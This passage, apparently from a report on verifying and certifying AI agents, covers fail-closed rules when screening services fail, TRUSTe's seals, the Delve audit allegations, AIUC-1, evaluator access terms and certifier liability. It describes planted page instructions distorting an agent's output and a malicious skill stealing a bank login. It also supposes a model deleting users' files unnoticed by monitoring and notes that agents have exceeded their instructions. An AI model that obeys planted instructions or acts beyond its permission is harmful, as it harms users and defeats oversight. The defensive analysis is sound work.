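Each check also needs a time limit of a few seconds, after which the agent proceeds as if the service had not answered. Without a limit, the agent could hang as the Macs did. The software around the model should apply these rules, since the model might skip them.

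The agent can keep reading fares when it cannot get a current revocation list, because the user loses little from a false fare unless the agent acts on it. It should still reject a certificate that has expired or has an invalid signature, since it can check both without contacting anyone. A week-old revocation list is acceptable for reading because an agent that stopped whenever an update was late would be useless on poor connections.

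If the service that screens pages for planted instructions is down, the agent can continue without its logins, private files or tools. A planted instruction can then distort what the agent writes, such as a summary of fares, but cannot make it send data to anyone else. The agent may reuse an old screening result only if the page's text is identical to the text that was screened, because an attacker can change a page at any time.

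Installing a skill should fail closed, because a malicious skill keeps its access after installation and the user can usually wait an hour for the scanner to recover. Even a check that failed open would have some value here. Langley made an exception for signed programs because an attacker who emails someone a bad program often cannot block that person's queries, and the publisher of a malicious skill is in a similar position. The 24-hour limit matches ClawHub's daily rescans.

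Skills that the agent already uses need a different rule, because if they all stopped whenever the scanner was unreachable, one outage could disable thousands of agents. The agent can keep running the files it already has for a few days and block only updates, but it should disable a skill immediately if the scanner changes its verdict to "malicious".

Payments should fail closed because they are hard to reverse, and because an attacker who can redirect a payment has good reason to block the check first. If one missing answer in 1,000 is due to an attack, as in the invented figures above, going ahead with a $1,000 payment loses $1 on average. Stopping makes sense if the delay costs the user less than that, which is likely when the user can approve the payment on a phone. For a $20 payment the average loss is two cents, so an operator might allow small payments to familiar payees, up to a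 daily limit. With a limit of $50, an attacker who kept the verifier offline for three days could take at most $150 from each user.

The agent can no longer ask Let's Encrypt and many other CAs in real time whether the payment website's certificate has been revoked. It has to combine a recent revocation list with key pinning, and get a current check of the payee from the payment provider. For payments that cannot wait, such as a fare that expires at midnight, the operator should arrange in advance a second way to pay that does not depend on the same verifier.

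## Safety certificates paid for by the party they certify

Operators can prepare for a verifier that doesn't answer more easily than for one that has a reason to give the wrong answer. Vendors of AI agents choose the auditors who certify their products, and an auditor that fails too many of them may lose business to a more lenient competitor. Websites had a similar arrangement with TRUSTe, which sold them privacy seals from the late 1990s. An economist later checked how the sites with seals behaved.

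### What the TRUSTe seal told visitors

A website could display TRUSTe's seal if it met the company's rules on handling visitors' data. eBay showed it on its registration page, and Microsoft put it at the top of its privacy policy. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal were safer than others.

Edelman looked up SiteAdvisor's ratings for about half a million websites that were among the most popular according to a large US internet provider. SiteAdvisor's software filled in each site's sign-up forms with a new email address and counted the messages that followed. It also used a virtual computer to install the programs each site offered and check for spyware. Edelman discloses in the paper that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

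| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. This may be because TRUSTe's customers ran complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways. To test this, Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with forms or downloads, and the link was weaker but still statistically significant.

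A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites have it more often than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also objected that two of the bad sites Edelman had named no longer had the seal. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of them, Maxmoolah, had kept the seal for at least 13 months. An email address given to Maxmoolah received 485 messages a week.

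TRUSTe's better argument was that the results reflected SiteAdvisor's way of rating sites. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it to bundle advertising software with its downloads, so a site could follow them all and still get a bad rating from SiteAdvisor. The study therefore doesn't prove that TRUSTe misapplied its rules in all 50 cases. But most visitors had never read the rules and probably took the seal to mean that the site was safe.

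### Why dishonest sites wanted the seal most

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which arises when one side of a deal knows more about itself than the other side does. For example, bad drivers may want more car insurance than good drivers, and an insurer that can't tell them apart ends up with too many bad drivers.

In an invented example, a seal costs $5,000 a year. A famous shop would gain only $3,000 from it, because customers already trust the shop. A site that secretly sells its users' email addresses would gain $20,000, because few people would sign up without some reassurance. If both can easily pass the certifier's checks, only the dishonest site has a reason to buy the seal.

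Now suppose the certifier charges the fee in advance and rejects 90% of dishonest applicants. The dishonest site's expected gain falls to $2,000, which is less than the fee, so it does not apply. An honest but little-known shop that would gain $8,000 still applies. A strict check therefore discourages dishonest sites from applying, as well as catching some of those that do.

TRUSTe's checks were not strict. It relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and by one count it had revoked only two seals in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and did not require a member to change anything in response to any of them. It had little financial reason to be stricter, since it earned a fee for each seal and nothing for a refusal.

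Adverse selection should get worse as dishonest sites discover that a seal is easy to obtain. Edelman found this pattern in TRUSTe's old membership lists. The share of untrustworthy members rose from zero of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures cover all members, not just the popular sites in the main comparison, and are approximate because Edelman applied recent ratings to earlier years.

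In theory, visitors should learn to ignore a seal like this, and websites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that the seal survived because some visitors learned slowly or never did. TRUSTe's respectable early members had given the seal a good reputation, which later members benefited from.

A competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely. Only three of its 287 members in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy. This is weak evidence that its checks worked, because a random sample of 287 sites would include three or fewer untrustworthy ones about 7% of the time. The strictness also limited the programme, which had a backlog of applications, reported issuing only 631 seals in total, and later closed to new applicants.

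### The annual checks that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every member once a year. In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also accused TRUSTe of letting members describe it as a non-profit after it became a commercial company in 2008.

TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe said the missed checks were less than 10% of the total. That is a fair defense of its overall diligence, but visitors could not tell which seals were out of date.

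Consumer groups called the payment "far too low to deter future violations". MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reports the FTC's reply that the payment reflected a significant portion of the fees TRUSTe had received for the reviews it skipped. The payment comes to less than $200 per missed review. A company that only has to give back part of what it earned has little to lose by skipping the work, especially if it might never be caught.

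The FTC (2015) approved the final settlement order in March of that year. The order forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process, and each violation could cost the company up to $16,000. TRUSTe also had to keep detailed records of its work under the US children's privacy law for ten years.

### The allegations against Delve

Many business customers in the United States expect a software supplier to have a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's security controls. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits and promised to make customers compliant in days. LiteLLM, whose library attackers compromised after the Trivy break-in, was reportedly a customer.

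In March 2026 an anonymous former customer of Delve accused the company of fraud (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The customer alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that the audit firms signed these without checking the evidence independently. The customer also alleged that Delve gave customers invented board minutes, which they could adopt with a click, and that more than 99% of its customers had used one of two audit firms over the previous six months.

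DeepDelver's account also shows why customers might go along with this. DeepDelver's company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it wanted to finish quickly and had no time to rewrite them. Delve had also cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations. A customer that mainly needs a report to close a sale has little reason to complain that the audit was too easy.

The main evidence is a set of leaked reports. In *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, Tekieli says that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Some repetition is normal because auditors commonly use standard wording, but Tekieli also says that all 259 reports of one type had the same typo and the same meaningless test data, which is harder to explain. Tekieli was writing for a company that sells whistleblowing software, and the figures come from DeepDelver's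 investigation.

Delve denies the allegations, saying that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports and that its templates are not invented evidence. In a video on 3 April, its founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). They said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

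According to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the company also offered free repeat audits and removed audit firms it considered substandard, and its chief executive said it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. A lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, a company affected by the LiteLLM attack, also names Delve as a defendant. The fraud allegations were still unproven in spring 2026.

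The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has since described a similar problem without naming Delve. Accounting firms in the US review one another's work, and Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) tells reviewers to look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If they suspect a problem, they may compare about five audits from different partners at the firm. Reading one report is often not enough, because a copied report can look reasonable on its own.

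A company that relies on a SOC 2 report usually cannot make this comparison, since it sees only its own suppliers' reports. Outsiders could compare hundreds of Delve's reports only because of a leak. Anyone can search the public logs of web certificates for patterns, which is how Andrew Ayer found Symantec's test certificates.

Even an honest audit might not have protected LiteLLM. An auditor could confirm that the company scanned its code for vulnerabilities without noticing that the scanner ran in the same environment as the publishing keys. DigiNotar had also passed its audits before an intruder took over its servers.

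### What AIUC-1 tells a buyer

The insurance start-up AIUC presents its certificate, AIUC-1, as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". The certificate's controls cover six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They address risks that SOC 2 does not, such as prompt injection and actions the user never authorised.

The vendor chooses the auditor that collects evidence and writes the report for the annual audit. AIUC runs the quarterly technical tests and accredits the auditors itself. By contrast, the AICPA governs SOC 2, and outside bodies accredit the organisations that certify companies under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

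Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the standard does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as one and which tools, data and uses the audit will cover. For example, a vendor could certify a customer-service agent that only answers questions, then sell a version that can also issue refunds. A buyer of the second version would learn little from the certificate about the risk of wrong refunds.

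Tencent's skill scanner went from poor to fairly good when researchers changed its language model, and an agent's behaviour could change just as much with a new one. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions, tools and data flows the auditor examined. A report that refers only to "the agent" probably does not cover the product they are buying.

Zeltser also recommends looking closely at the tests for safety and society. These areas depend heavily on judgement, and a vendor can satisfy some of the controls with documents alone. For example, a written policy against harmful advice doesn't show how often the agent gives it. A buyer who has those details can treat the certificate as useful evidence that someone tested a particular agent for particular problems.

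### When insurance makes a certifier strict

AIUC sells insurance for the agents it certifies, and its founders say this gives it a reason to be careful. It could have to pay for an agent's mistakes, whereas TRUSTe lost nothing directly when a company with its seal misbehaved. But AIUC also earns money from certificates and policies, so the strength of its incentive depends on the insurance terms.

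Suppose an insurer earns $20,000 for certifying an agent and $50,000 for insuring it. The agent is badly made and has a 5% chance of causing a $2 million loss during the year. These figures are invented and leave out the insurer's running costs.

| What the vendor buys | Insurer's income | Expected payout | Expected profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate and full insurance | $70,000 | $100,000 | −$30,000 |
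| Certificate and insurance up to $500,000 | $70,000 | $25,000 | +$45,000 |
| Certificate only | $20,000 | $0 | +$20,000 |

An insurer that certifies an agent has a financial reason to reject it only if the insurer would have to cover the full amount of any loss the agent causes. If the policy has a low limit, or the vendor does not buy a policy, certifying the agent is profitable even though the agent is just as dangerous.

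The insurer could also charge more instead of refusing. At a premium of $100,000, it would make money on the badly made agent even with full cover, but the buyer would see the same certificate as if the premium had been low. Buyers might learn more from the premium than from the certificate if vendors were willing to disclose what they paid.

Some harm never leads to a claim. If an agent leaks private messages and the people affected never find out, the insurer pays nothing. A very large loss can also weaken the insurer's incentive to be careful. Many certified agents may use the same model, so one flaw could produce hundreds of claims at once. A start-up insurer that could not pay them would go bankrupt, and its investors would lose only what they had put in.

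AIUC's founders are right that insurance can make a certifier more careful, and an insurer that keeps good claims records could learn which tests predict real failures. But a buyer should find out whether the vendor is insured, for how much, and how much of the risk AIUC keeps instead of passing it to other insurers. If AIUC keeps little of the risk, its position is closer to TRUSTe's.

### Terms of access for outside evaluators

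AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI also let outside organisations test their models. An evaluator depends on the developer for access, so the terms of that access affect what it can find and what the public can learn. The two contracts below are invented.

| | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to test | The evaluator | The developer |
| What the evaluator can see | The model and the developer's monitoring records | The model only |
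| What the developer can redact | Details that would help attackers | Anything it considers confidential |
| When the report appears | When the evaluator is ready | When the developer agrees |

Suppose the model sometimes deletes users' files without permission, and the developer's monitoring misses most of these cases. Under contract A, the evaluator could find both problems and publish examples. Under contract B, the evaluator could not find the monitoring failure, and would find the deletions only if the developer had asked for a test that revealed them.

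A developer could remove the examples from the evaluator's report by calling them confidential, and delay the report until the model was on sale. Readers would then learn the evaluator's opinion but not have the evidence to judge it.

Contract A still leaves a conflict of interest if the developer chose the evaluator and can decline to invite it again. An evaluator that values its access then has some reason to avoid upsetting the developer, even if the developer can't veto its reports. Bank examiners are in a stronger position because they work for a public regulator, and a bank can't choose them or send them away.

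### Ways to reduce the conflict

Auditors have less reason to please vendors that cannot choose them. AIUC already accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, so it could assign one to each vendor at random. Random assignment would have limited value at first because few firms are accredited, and AIUC would still run the technical tests and issue the certificates itself.

Pollution auditing provides good evidence for random assignment. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the real levels were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other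 people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants reduced their pollution.

The repeated measurements were probably important, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee could otherwise do less work. Repeating a pollution reading is easier than checking a judgement about whether an agent is safe, but a certifier could still give a second team the same agent and test cases, then investigate large differences between the results.

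Publishing failures would help buyers judge the certifier as well as the vendor. Edelman proposed making certifiers publish the complaints they receive, much as the US Department of Transportation publishes complaints about airlines. For agents, a public register could list every audit when it begins and later record whether the vendor passed, failed or withdrew. If audits were listed only once they finished, a vendor that was about to fail could withdraw without leaving a record and try a more lenient auditor.

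Vendors have an obvious reason to avoid a register like this, so large buyers would probably have to insist on it. The certifier would also have to keep some details of a weakness private until the vendor had fixed it, since they could help attackers. The certifier could still publish the result immediately and set a date for releasing the rest.

The most direct remedy is for the people who rely on a certificate to pay for it. If 20 hospitals wanted to use the same agent, they could each contribute $5,000 to a $100,000 evaluation and choose the evaluator together. But a twenty-first hospital could wait for the results and pay nothing, and if enough hospitals waited, nobody would commission the work. Restricting the report to those who paid would solve this, but it would keep the findings from patients and smaller clinics.

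Buyers can also have conflicts of interest. A hospital manager who has already promised to introduce the agent may prefer an evaluator who will approve it quickly. It would be safer to let someone who is accountable for the harm if the agent fails, such as the hospital's head of patient safety, choose the evaluator.

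## Who is liable when a certifier is wrong

Even a carefully chosen evaluator can certify a dangerous product, and people harmed as a result may seek compensation from it. Courts have little experience with such claims about AI agents. But French and German courts have spent more than a decade on claims against a company that certified defective breast implants, and their judgments show what a victim has to prove.

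### The PIP breast implants

Between 2001 and 2010, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold nearly a million defective breast implants around the world. To sell them in the European Union, PIP had to put a CE mark on them, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. It first had to hire a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products, and it hired the German company TÜV Rheinland.

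TÜV had to assess PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also examined the design file, which named the silicone gel PIP was supposed to use. Its auditors inspected PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and found no breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*.

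From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a cheap gel of its own instead of the approved one from NuSil. According to *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), TÜV always announced its visits, so PIP switched to the approved gel beforehand and hid all signs of the other one. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. Estimates put the number of victims at 400,000, most of them in Latin America.

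PIP went into liquidation two weeks after that inspection, and a court later sentenced its founder to four years in prison. PIP's liability insurance covered only certain territories. The Gerichtshof der Europäischen Union ruled in *Urteil in der Rechtssache C-581/18* (2020) that claimants could not use the EU's general ban on nationality discrimination to challenge that limit. For many of the women, TÜV was therefore the only defendant likely to be able to pay.

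### What a notified body had to inspect

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that its auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the rules on medical devices required.

In *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who end up with the device, and that national law governs when a careless notified body has to compensate them.

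The Bundesgerichtshof still dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017, four months after the EU ruling, according to the case history attached to its *VII ZR 36/14* (2016).

### Why French courts reached different results

French courts also had to decide whether TÜV had been careless, and their answers varied for ten years:

| Date | Court | Decision on TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | Liable |
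| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Not at fault |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court | Overturns the 2015 decision |
| January 2021 | Appeal court, Versailles | Rejects claims from more than 200 women living in Sweden |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Liable, in a separate group of cases |
| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | Liable, but only from September 2006 to April 2010 |
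| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Confirms TÜV's breach; overturns the Versailles decision and the Paris time limit |

The strongest evidence against TÜV was in PIP's purchasing records. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) explains that PIP bought no NuSil gel at all in 2004, although it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from the records but had not falsified the NuSil entries. The appeal court in Aix concluded that this mismatch was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud because staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. TÜV could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

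TÜV argued that the comparison was much harder than it sounds, because its auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, work out how much PIP needed for one type of implant, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It saw no reason to do this without a warning sign, and said that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' until late 2009.

This objection has some force, because the EU court had said that a notified body need not read business records unless something looks wrong, and here the warning sign was in those records. The French judges relied on the fact that TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department during their visits. On that view, TÜV should have noticed an obvious gap in the records it was already checking, even though it did not have to look for more.

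TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasises that French criminal courts had found TÜV Rheinland to be a victim of PIP's fraud. This is consistent with the civil judgments, since a company can be both deceived and careless. The Cour de cassation also upheld the liability of TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary, which had carried out inspections as a subcontractor. An auditor that carries out inspections for a certifier could therefore be liable along with the certifier.

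The 2023 decision did not settle how much TÜV owed. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed the missing purchases in November 2004. The Cour de cassation called this contradictory and sent the remaining questions to the appeal court in Lyon, whose decisions the parties could appeal again. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two further Cour de cassation rulings from 2024 that the certifier could be liable.

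The women waited for a final award throughout the litigation. In 2013, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 1,700 of them an advance of €3,400 each. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reported that the women technically had to repay the money when TÜV won in 2015, though TÜV had not decided whether to ask for it. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) later awarded provisional sums of €3,000 or €6,000.

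The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that the court accepted 13,456 claims but rejected 6,205 because the documents did not prove that the women had the model TÜV had certified. Someone suing over a malicious skill could have the same difficulty if they had no record of which version their agent installed.

### Does a certifier owe a duty to people who never hired it?

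The women had no contract with TÜV, so all these cases depended on whether a certifier must take care to protect people who never hired it. In the 2020 German case, a health insurer sought €50,287.15 for the cost of 26 women's operations. It first argued that TÜV's contract with PIP also protected patients. The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed because PIP had signed the contract to gain access to the market, not to protect its customers' health.

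The insurer's other argument was based on tort law, which can apply between parties who have no contract. The Bundesgerichtshof held that medical device rules exist partly to protect patients, so a notified body that breaks them can be liable. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether TÜV had broken them. This reasoning would be harder to apply to a voluntary certificate such as AIUC-1, because no law requires a vendor to get one or sets out the certifier's duties.

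Courts in Britain and the United States have been wary of negligence claims by people who relied on a certifier but were not its clients, especially when the loss is financial. In 1931, New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim by a lender that had relied on an accountant's careless audit of a borrower. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The operator of a skill scanner could make the same argument, since one wrong verdict can affect thousands of strangers whose losses the operator cannot predict.

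Britain's House of Lords reached a similar result in a 1995 case about a ship called the Nicholas H. An inspector had let the ship sail with temporary repairs to a cracked hull, and it sank with cargo worth about $6 million. The judges decided that the inspector's employer, which certified ships, owed no duty to the cargo's owners, partly because shipping contracts and insurance already divided such losses.

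An injured person has a better chance of holding a certifier liable. In 1969 a California appeal court allowed a woman to sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping magazine after she slipped in shoes that carried its seal of approval. The publisher had put its seal on the shoes to encourage people to buy them, so it should have expected her to rely on the seal. A company that advertises a safety certificate for agents is in a similar position, but the harm from a bad agent will more often be stolen money than physical injury.

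### How verifiers limit what they pay

Verifiers also use contracts to limit their liability. Some certificate authorities publish a relying party agreement, which is meant to bind anyone who relies on their certificates. VeriSign's agreement, for example, required people to accept that they were "solely responsible for deciding whether or not to rely" on a certificate. But a browser makes that decision in a fraction of a second, and hardly any of its users have heard of the agreement, so a court might refuse to hold them to it.

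A contract may also cap the total for everyone harmed by one certificate. If DigiNotar had owed at most $100,000 for the false Google certificate used in Iran, an equal split among the 298,140 internet addresses that investigators counted would have paid about 34 cents each. The CA/Browser Forum's rules for extended validation certificates forbid a certificate authority from limiting its liability for a proven claim to less than $2,000 per relying party. Ordinary certificates have no such minimum, and Let's Encrypt accepts no liability for losses.

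Security companies use similar terms. In its standard terms, CrowdStrike warns that its products are "not fault-tolerant" and does not promise that it will find every threat. Such terms are partly reasonable, because a vendor that insured every customer against every attack would have to charge far more. But the same terms can protect a vendor that made an avoidable mistake.

A lawsuit by Delta Air Lines is testing how far such terms limit a vendor's liability. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights after a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed its computers in July 2024. It then sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court, claiming more than $500 million in losses. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions, and blamed Delta for recovering more slowly than other airlines.

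Delta's best chance of avoiding the cap is to prove gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. Delta says CrowdStrike would have found the fault by testing the update on a single computer. In May 2025 the judge let Delta pursue its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, along with part of its fraud claim. The ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was at fault or how much it might owe.

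Passengers had less success. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their proposed class action against CrowdStrike in 2025, finding that the federal airline deregulation law blocked their claims. The passengers had not agreed to CrowdStrike's liability cap, but they also had no contract to enforce.

### When the law presumes that the verifier was at fault

EU law treats some verifiers more strictly. Under Article 13 of the eIDAS regulation, a provider of trust services, such as digital signatures or website certificates, is liable for harm it causes by intentionally or negligently breaking the regulation. The victim doesn't have to be a customer under the regulation, which removes the problem that the PIP patients faced.

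Someone harmed by an ordinary provider has to prove that the provider was negligent. If the provider is "qualified", like the state-supervised CAs under Article 45, the law presumes negligence and the provider has to disprove it. This makes sense because the provider has the logs, staff and procedures that show what went wrong. A Gmail user in Iran, for example, could not have known that DigiNotar's servers shared one weak password.

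The victim still has to prove that the provider broke the rules and that this caused the loss. A provider can also limit its liability by telling customers in advance about limits on the use of its service, as long as other people can see those limits too. For example, it could state in a certificate that people should not rely on it for payments above €10,000.

A right to compensation is also worth little if the provider cannot pay, and DigiNotar went bankrupt within three months of its break-in. Qualified providers must therefore have enough money or insurance to cover such claims. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to services that vouch for an agent's identity, since they do similar work. The rule would be harsher on skill scanners, because even a careful scanner misses some malicious skills and would have to prove each time that it had been careful.

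### What EU law says about agents

The EU's AI Act sets safety duties for AI systems in "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit decisions and some medical devices. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. An agent that only books flights would usually not count as high-risk.

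The Act requires deployers, the companies that use a high-risk system, to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. A company could not meet these duties just by pointing to the agent's safety certificate.

The Act also uses notified bodies, as TÜV was for PIP. They must be independent of the provider and normally need liability insurance. But for most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system, so there will often be no outside certifier to sue. Where there is one, the Act requires regular audits but does not require any to be unannounced. After the PIP scandal, the EU required notified bodies for medical devices to make at least one unannounced visit every five years. A similar rule for AI could have an auditor test the live system without warning,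 in case the provider had prepared a special version for the audit.

Regulators can fine a notified body up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking its main duties, but the fines don't go to the victims. The Act gives victims no general right to compensation, and in 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Victims could still argue in national courts that the Act exists to protect them, as the German insurer did with the rules on medical devices.

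The EU's new Product Liability Directive helps some victims. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. The victim has to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one too difficult to prove. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that the court also considers a product's ability to keep learning after its release when deciding whether it is defective.

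The manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape this liability. But the directive covers only individuals, and only for injury, property damage and the loss of data they don't use for work. It does not cover money that a malicious skill steals from a bank account. It also excludes free, open-source software that developers supply outside any business. A certifier is not usually the manufacturer of the product it approves.

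### California's proposal to protect certified developers

In 2025 California's legislature considered SB 813, under which the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI systems. In an early version, a developer could have defended itself against claims for injury or property damage by showing that its system was certified when the harm happened.

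Supporters argued that specialists could update technical standards faster than a legislature. Developers would also have had a strong reason to meet those standards voluntarily, because certification would have reduced the threat of lawsuits. At present, a developer may spend a lot on safety without knowing whether a jury will consider it enough. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a certifier that did its job badly.

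Critics objected that injured people would lose their best chance of compensation because of a decision they had no say in. The certifiers would also have had the same conflict of interest as TRUSTe, with more at stake, because a developer with an SB 813 certificate could have avoided paying for the harm it caused. If a similar law had protected PIP, a lenient certifier could have prevented the patients from suing the manufacturer as well.

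One compromise is to treat certification as evidence of care that a victim could rebut, for example by showing that the developer hid a fault. Another is to make the certifier pay when its certificate blocks a valid claim, though this would probably make certification expensive.

The bill stalled in the state Senate. California instead enacted SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not protect them from lawsuits in return for a private certificate.

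### Who would pay for a $50,000 loss

Suppose the owner of a small design business pays a local IT firm to operate an AI agent for her. She asks the agent to sort her invoices, and it installs a skill from a marketplace that labels the skill "benign" because an outside scanner did. The skill copies the login for her business bank account, and a thief takes $50,000. The legal details would depend on where she lived.

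Her strongest legal claim is against the skill's author, who stole from her. The main obstacle is finding the author, since a thief can publish a skill under a false name and move the money within minutes. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a related difficulty with agents, which can copy themselves, work in groups and disappear before anyone investigates. If several agents from different companies had handled her invoices, she might not be able to show which one installed the skill.

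The scanning company rated the skill harmless, but it would argue that it owed her no duty because it had no contract with her, her loss was purely financial, and it may not have known she existed. She would also have to prove that the company was careless, not just wrong. Her best evidence would be a warning sign like PIP's missing gel. If the scanner had already flagged the same malicious instructions in another skill, as happened with two of the skills Unit 42 found on ClawHub, the company would have difficulty defending its "benign" verdict.

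The marketplace chose the scanner and displayed the label. In the United States, its main defence would be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from many claims over content that other people provide. The claimant could argue that she was suing over the marketplace's own label, not the skill. The marketplace would then probably point to its terms, which may say that a favourable label is no guarantee. If the IT firm accepted those terms but she did not, she could argue that they did not bind her.

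She would argue that the agent's developer was at fault because it designed the agent to install skills without asking her and gave those skills access to her bank login. Blycha and colleagues report that California has already sued a developer, OpenAI, alleging in November 2026 that it had endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. But American product liability law generally does not cover purely financial losses, and the EU's new directive does not cover them either. If the developer gave the software away, its licence probably also disclaims liability.

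The IT firm is probably the best party for her to sue, because she has a contract with it and knows where to find it. The firm could not avoid liability by blaming the agent. In the Canadian case Moffatt v. Air Canada, a tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha and colleagues argue that because agents have repeatedly and publicly exceeded their instructions, the companies that use them should expect this kind of harm even if they can't predict exactly how it will happen.

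The firm would argue that relying on a "benign" label was reasonable, since most of its competitors do the same. She could reply that a careful operator would have kept her bank login away from a newly installed skill, whatever the label said. Even if she won, the contract might cap her damages. If the cap were a year's fees and she paid $200 a month, she would get $2,400, less than 5% of her loss. To recover more, she would have to persuade a court to set the cap aside, as Delta is trying to do with CrowdStrike's.

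If she had run the agent herself, she would have no operator to sue. Her bank might not help either, because the US rules that limit customers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers protect consumer accounts, not business ones. Before letting an agent use the account, she should therefore set a low transfer limit and check whether her insurance covers theft by malicious software. If an IT firm runs the agent for her, she could also ask it to accept liability for at least as much money as the agent can access.

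## Plans to certify AI agents the way websites are certified

A victim who wants compensation has to know whose agent caused the harm and who vouched for that agent. Several plans would make this easier by giving agents credentials modelled on website certificates. DigiCert, a certificate authority, sells one such system. Two researchers at a Californian university have built another, called Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI). ERC-8004, proposed by employees of Google, Coinbase and other organisations, records agents in public registries on a blockchain. Two law professors and a philosopher want a state registry instead.

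| Plan | Who issues the credential | What it attests | How it ends | Who can exclude a bad issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
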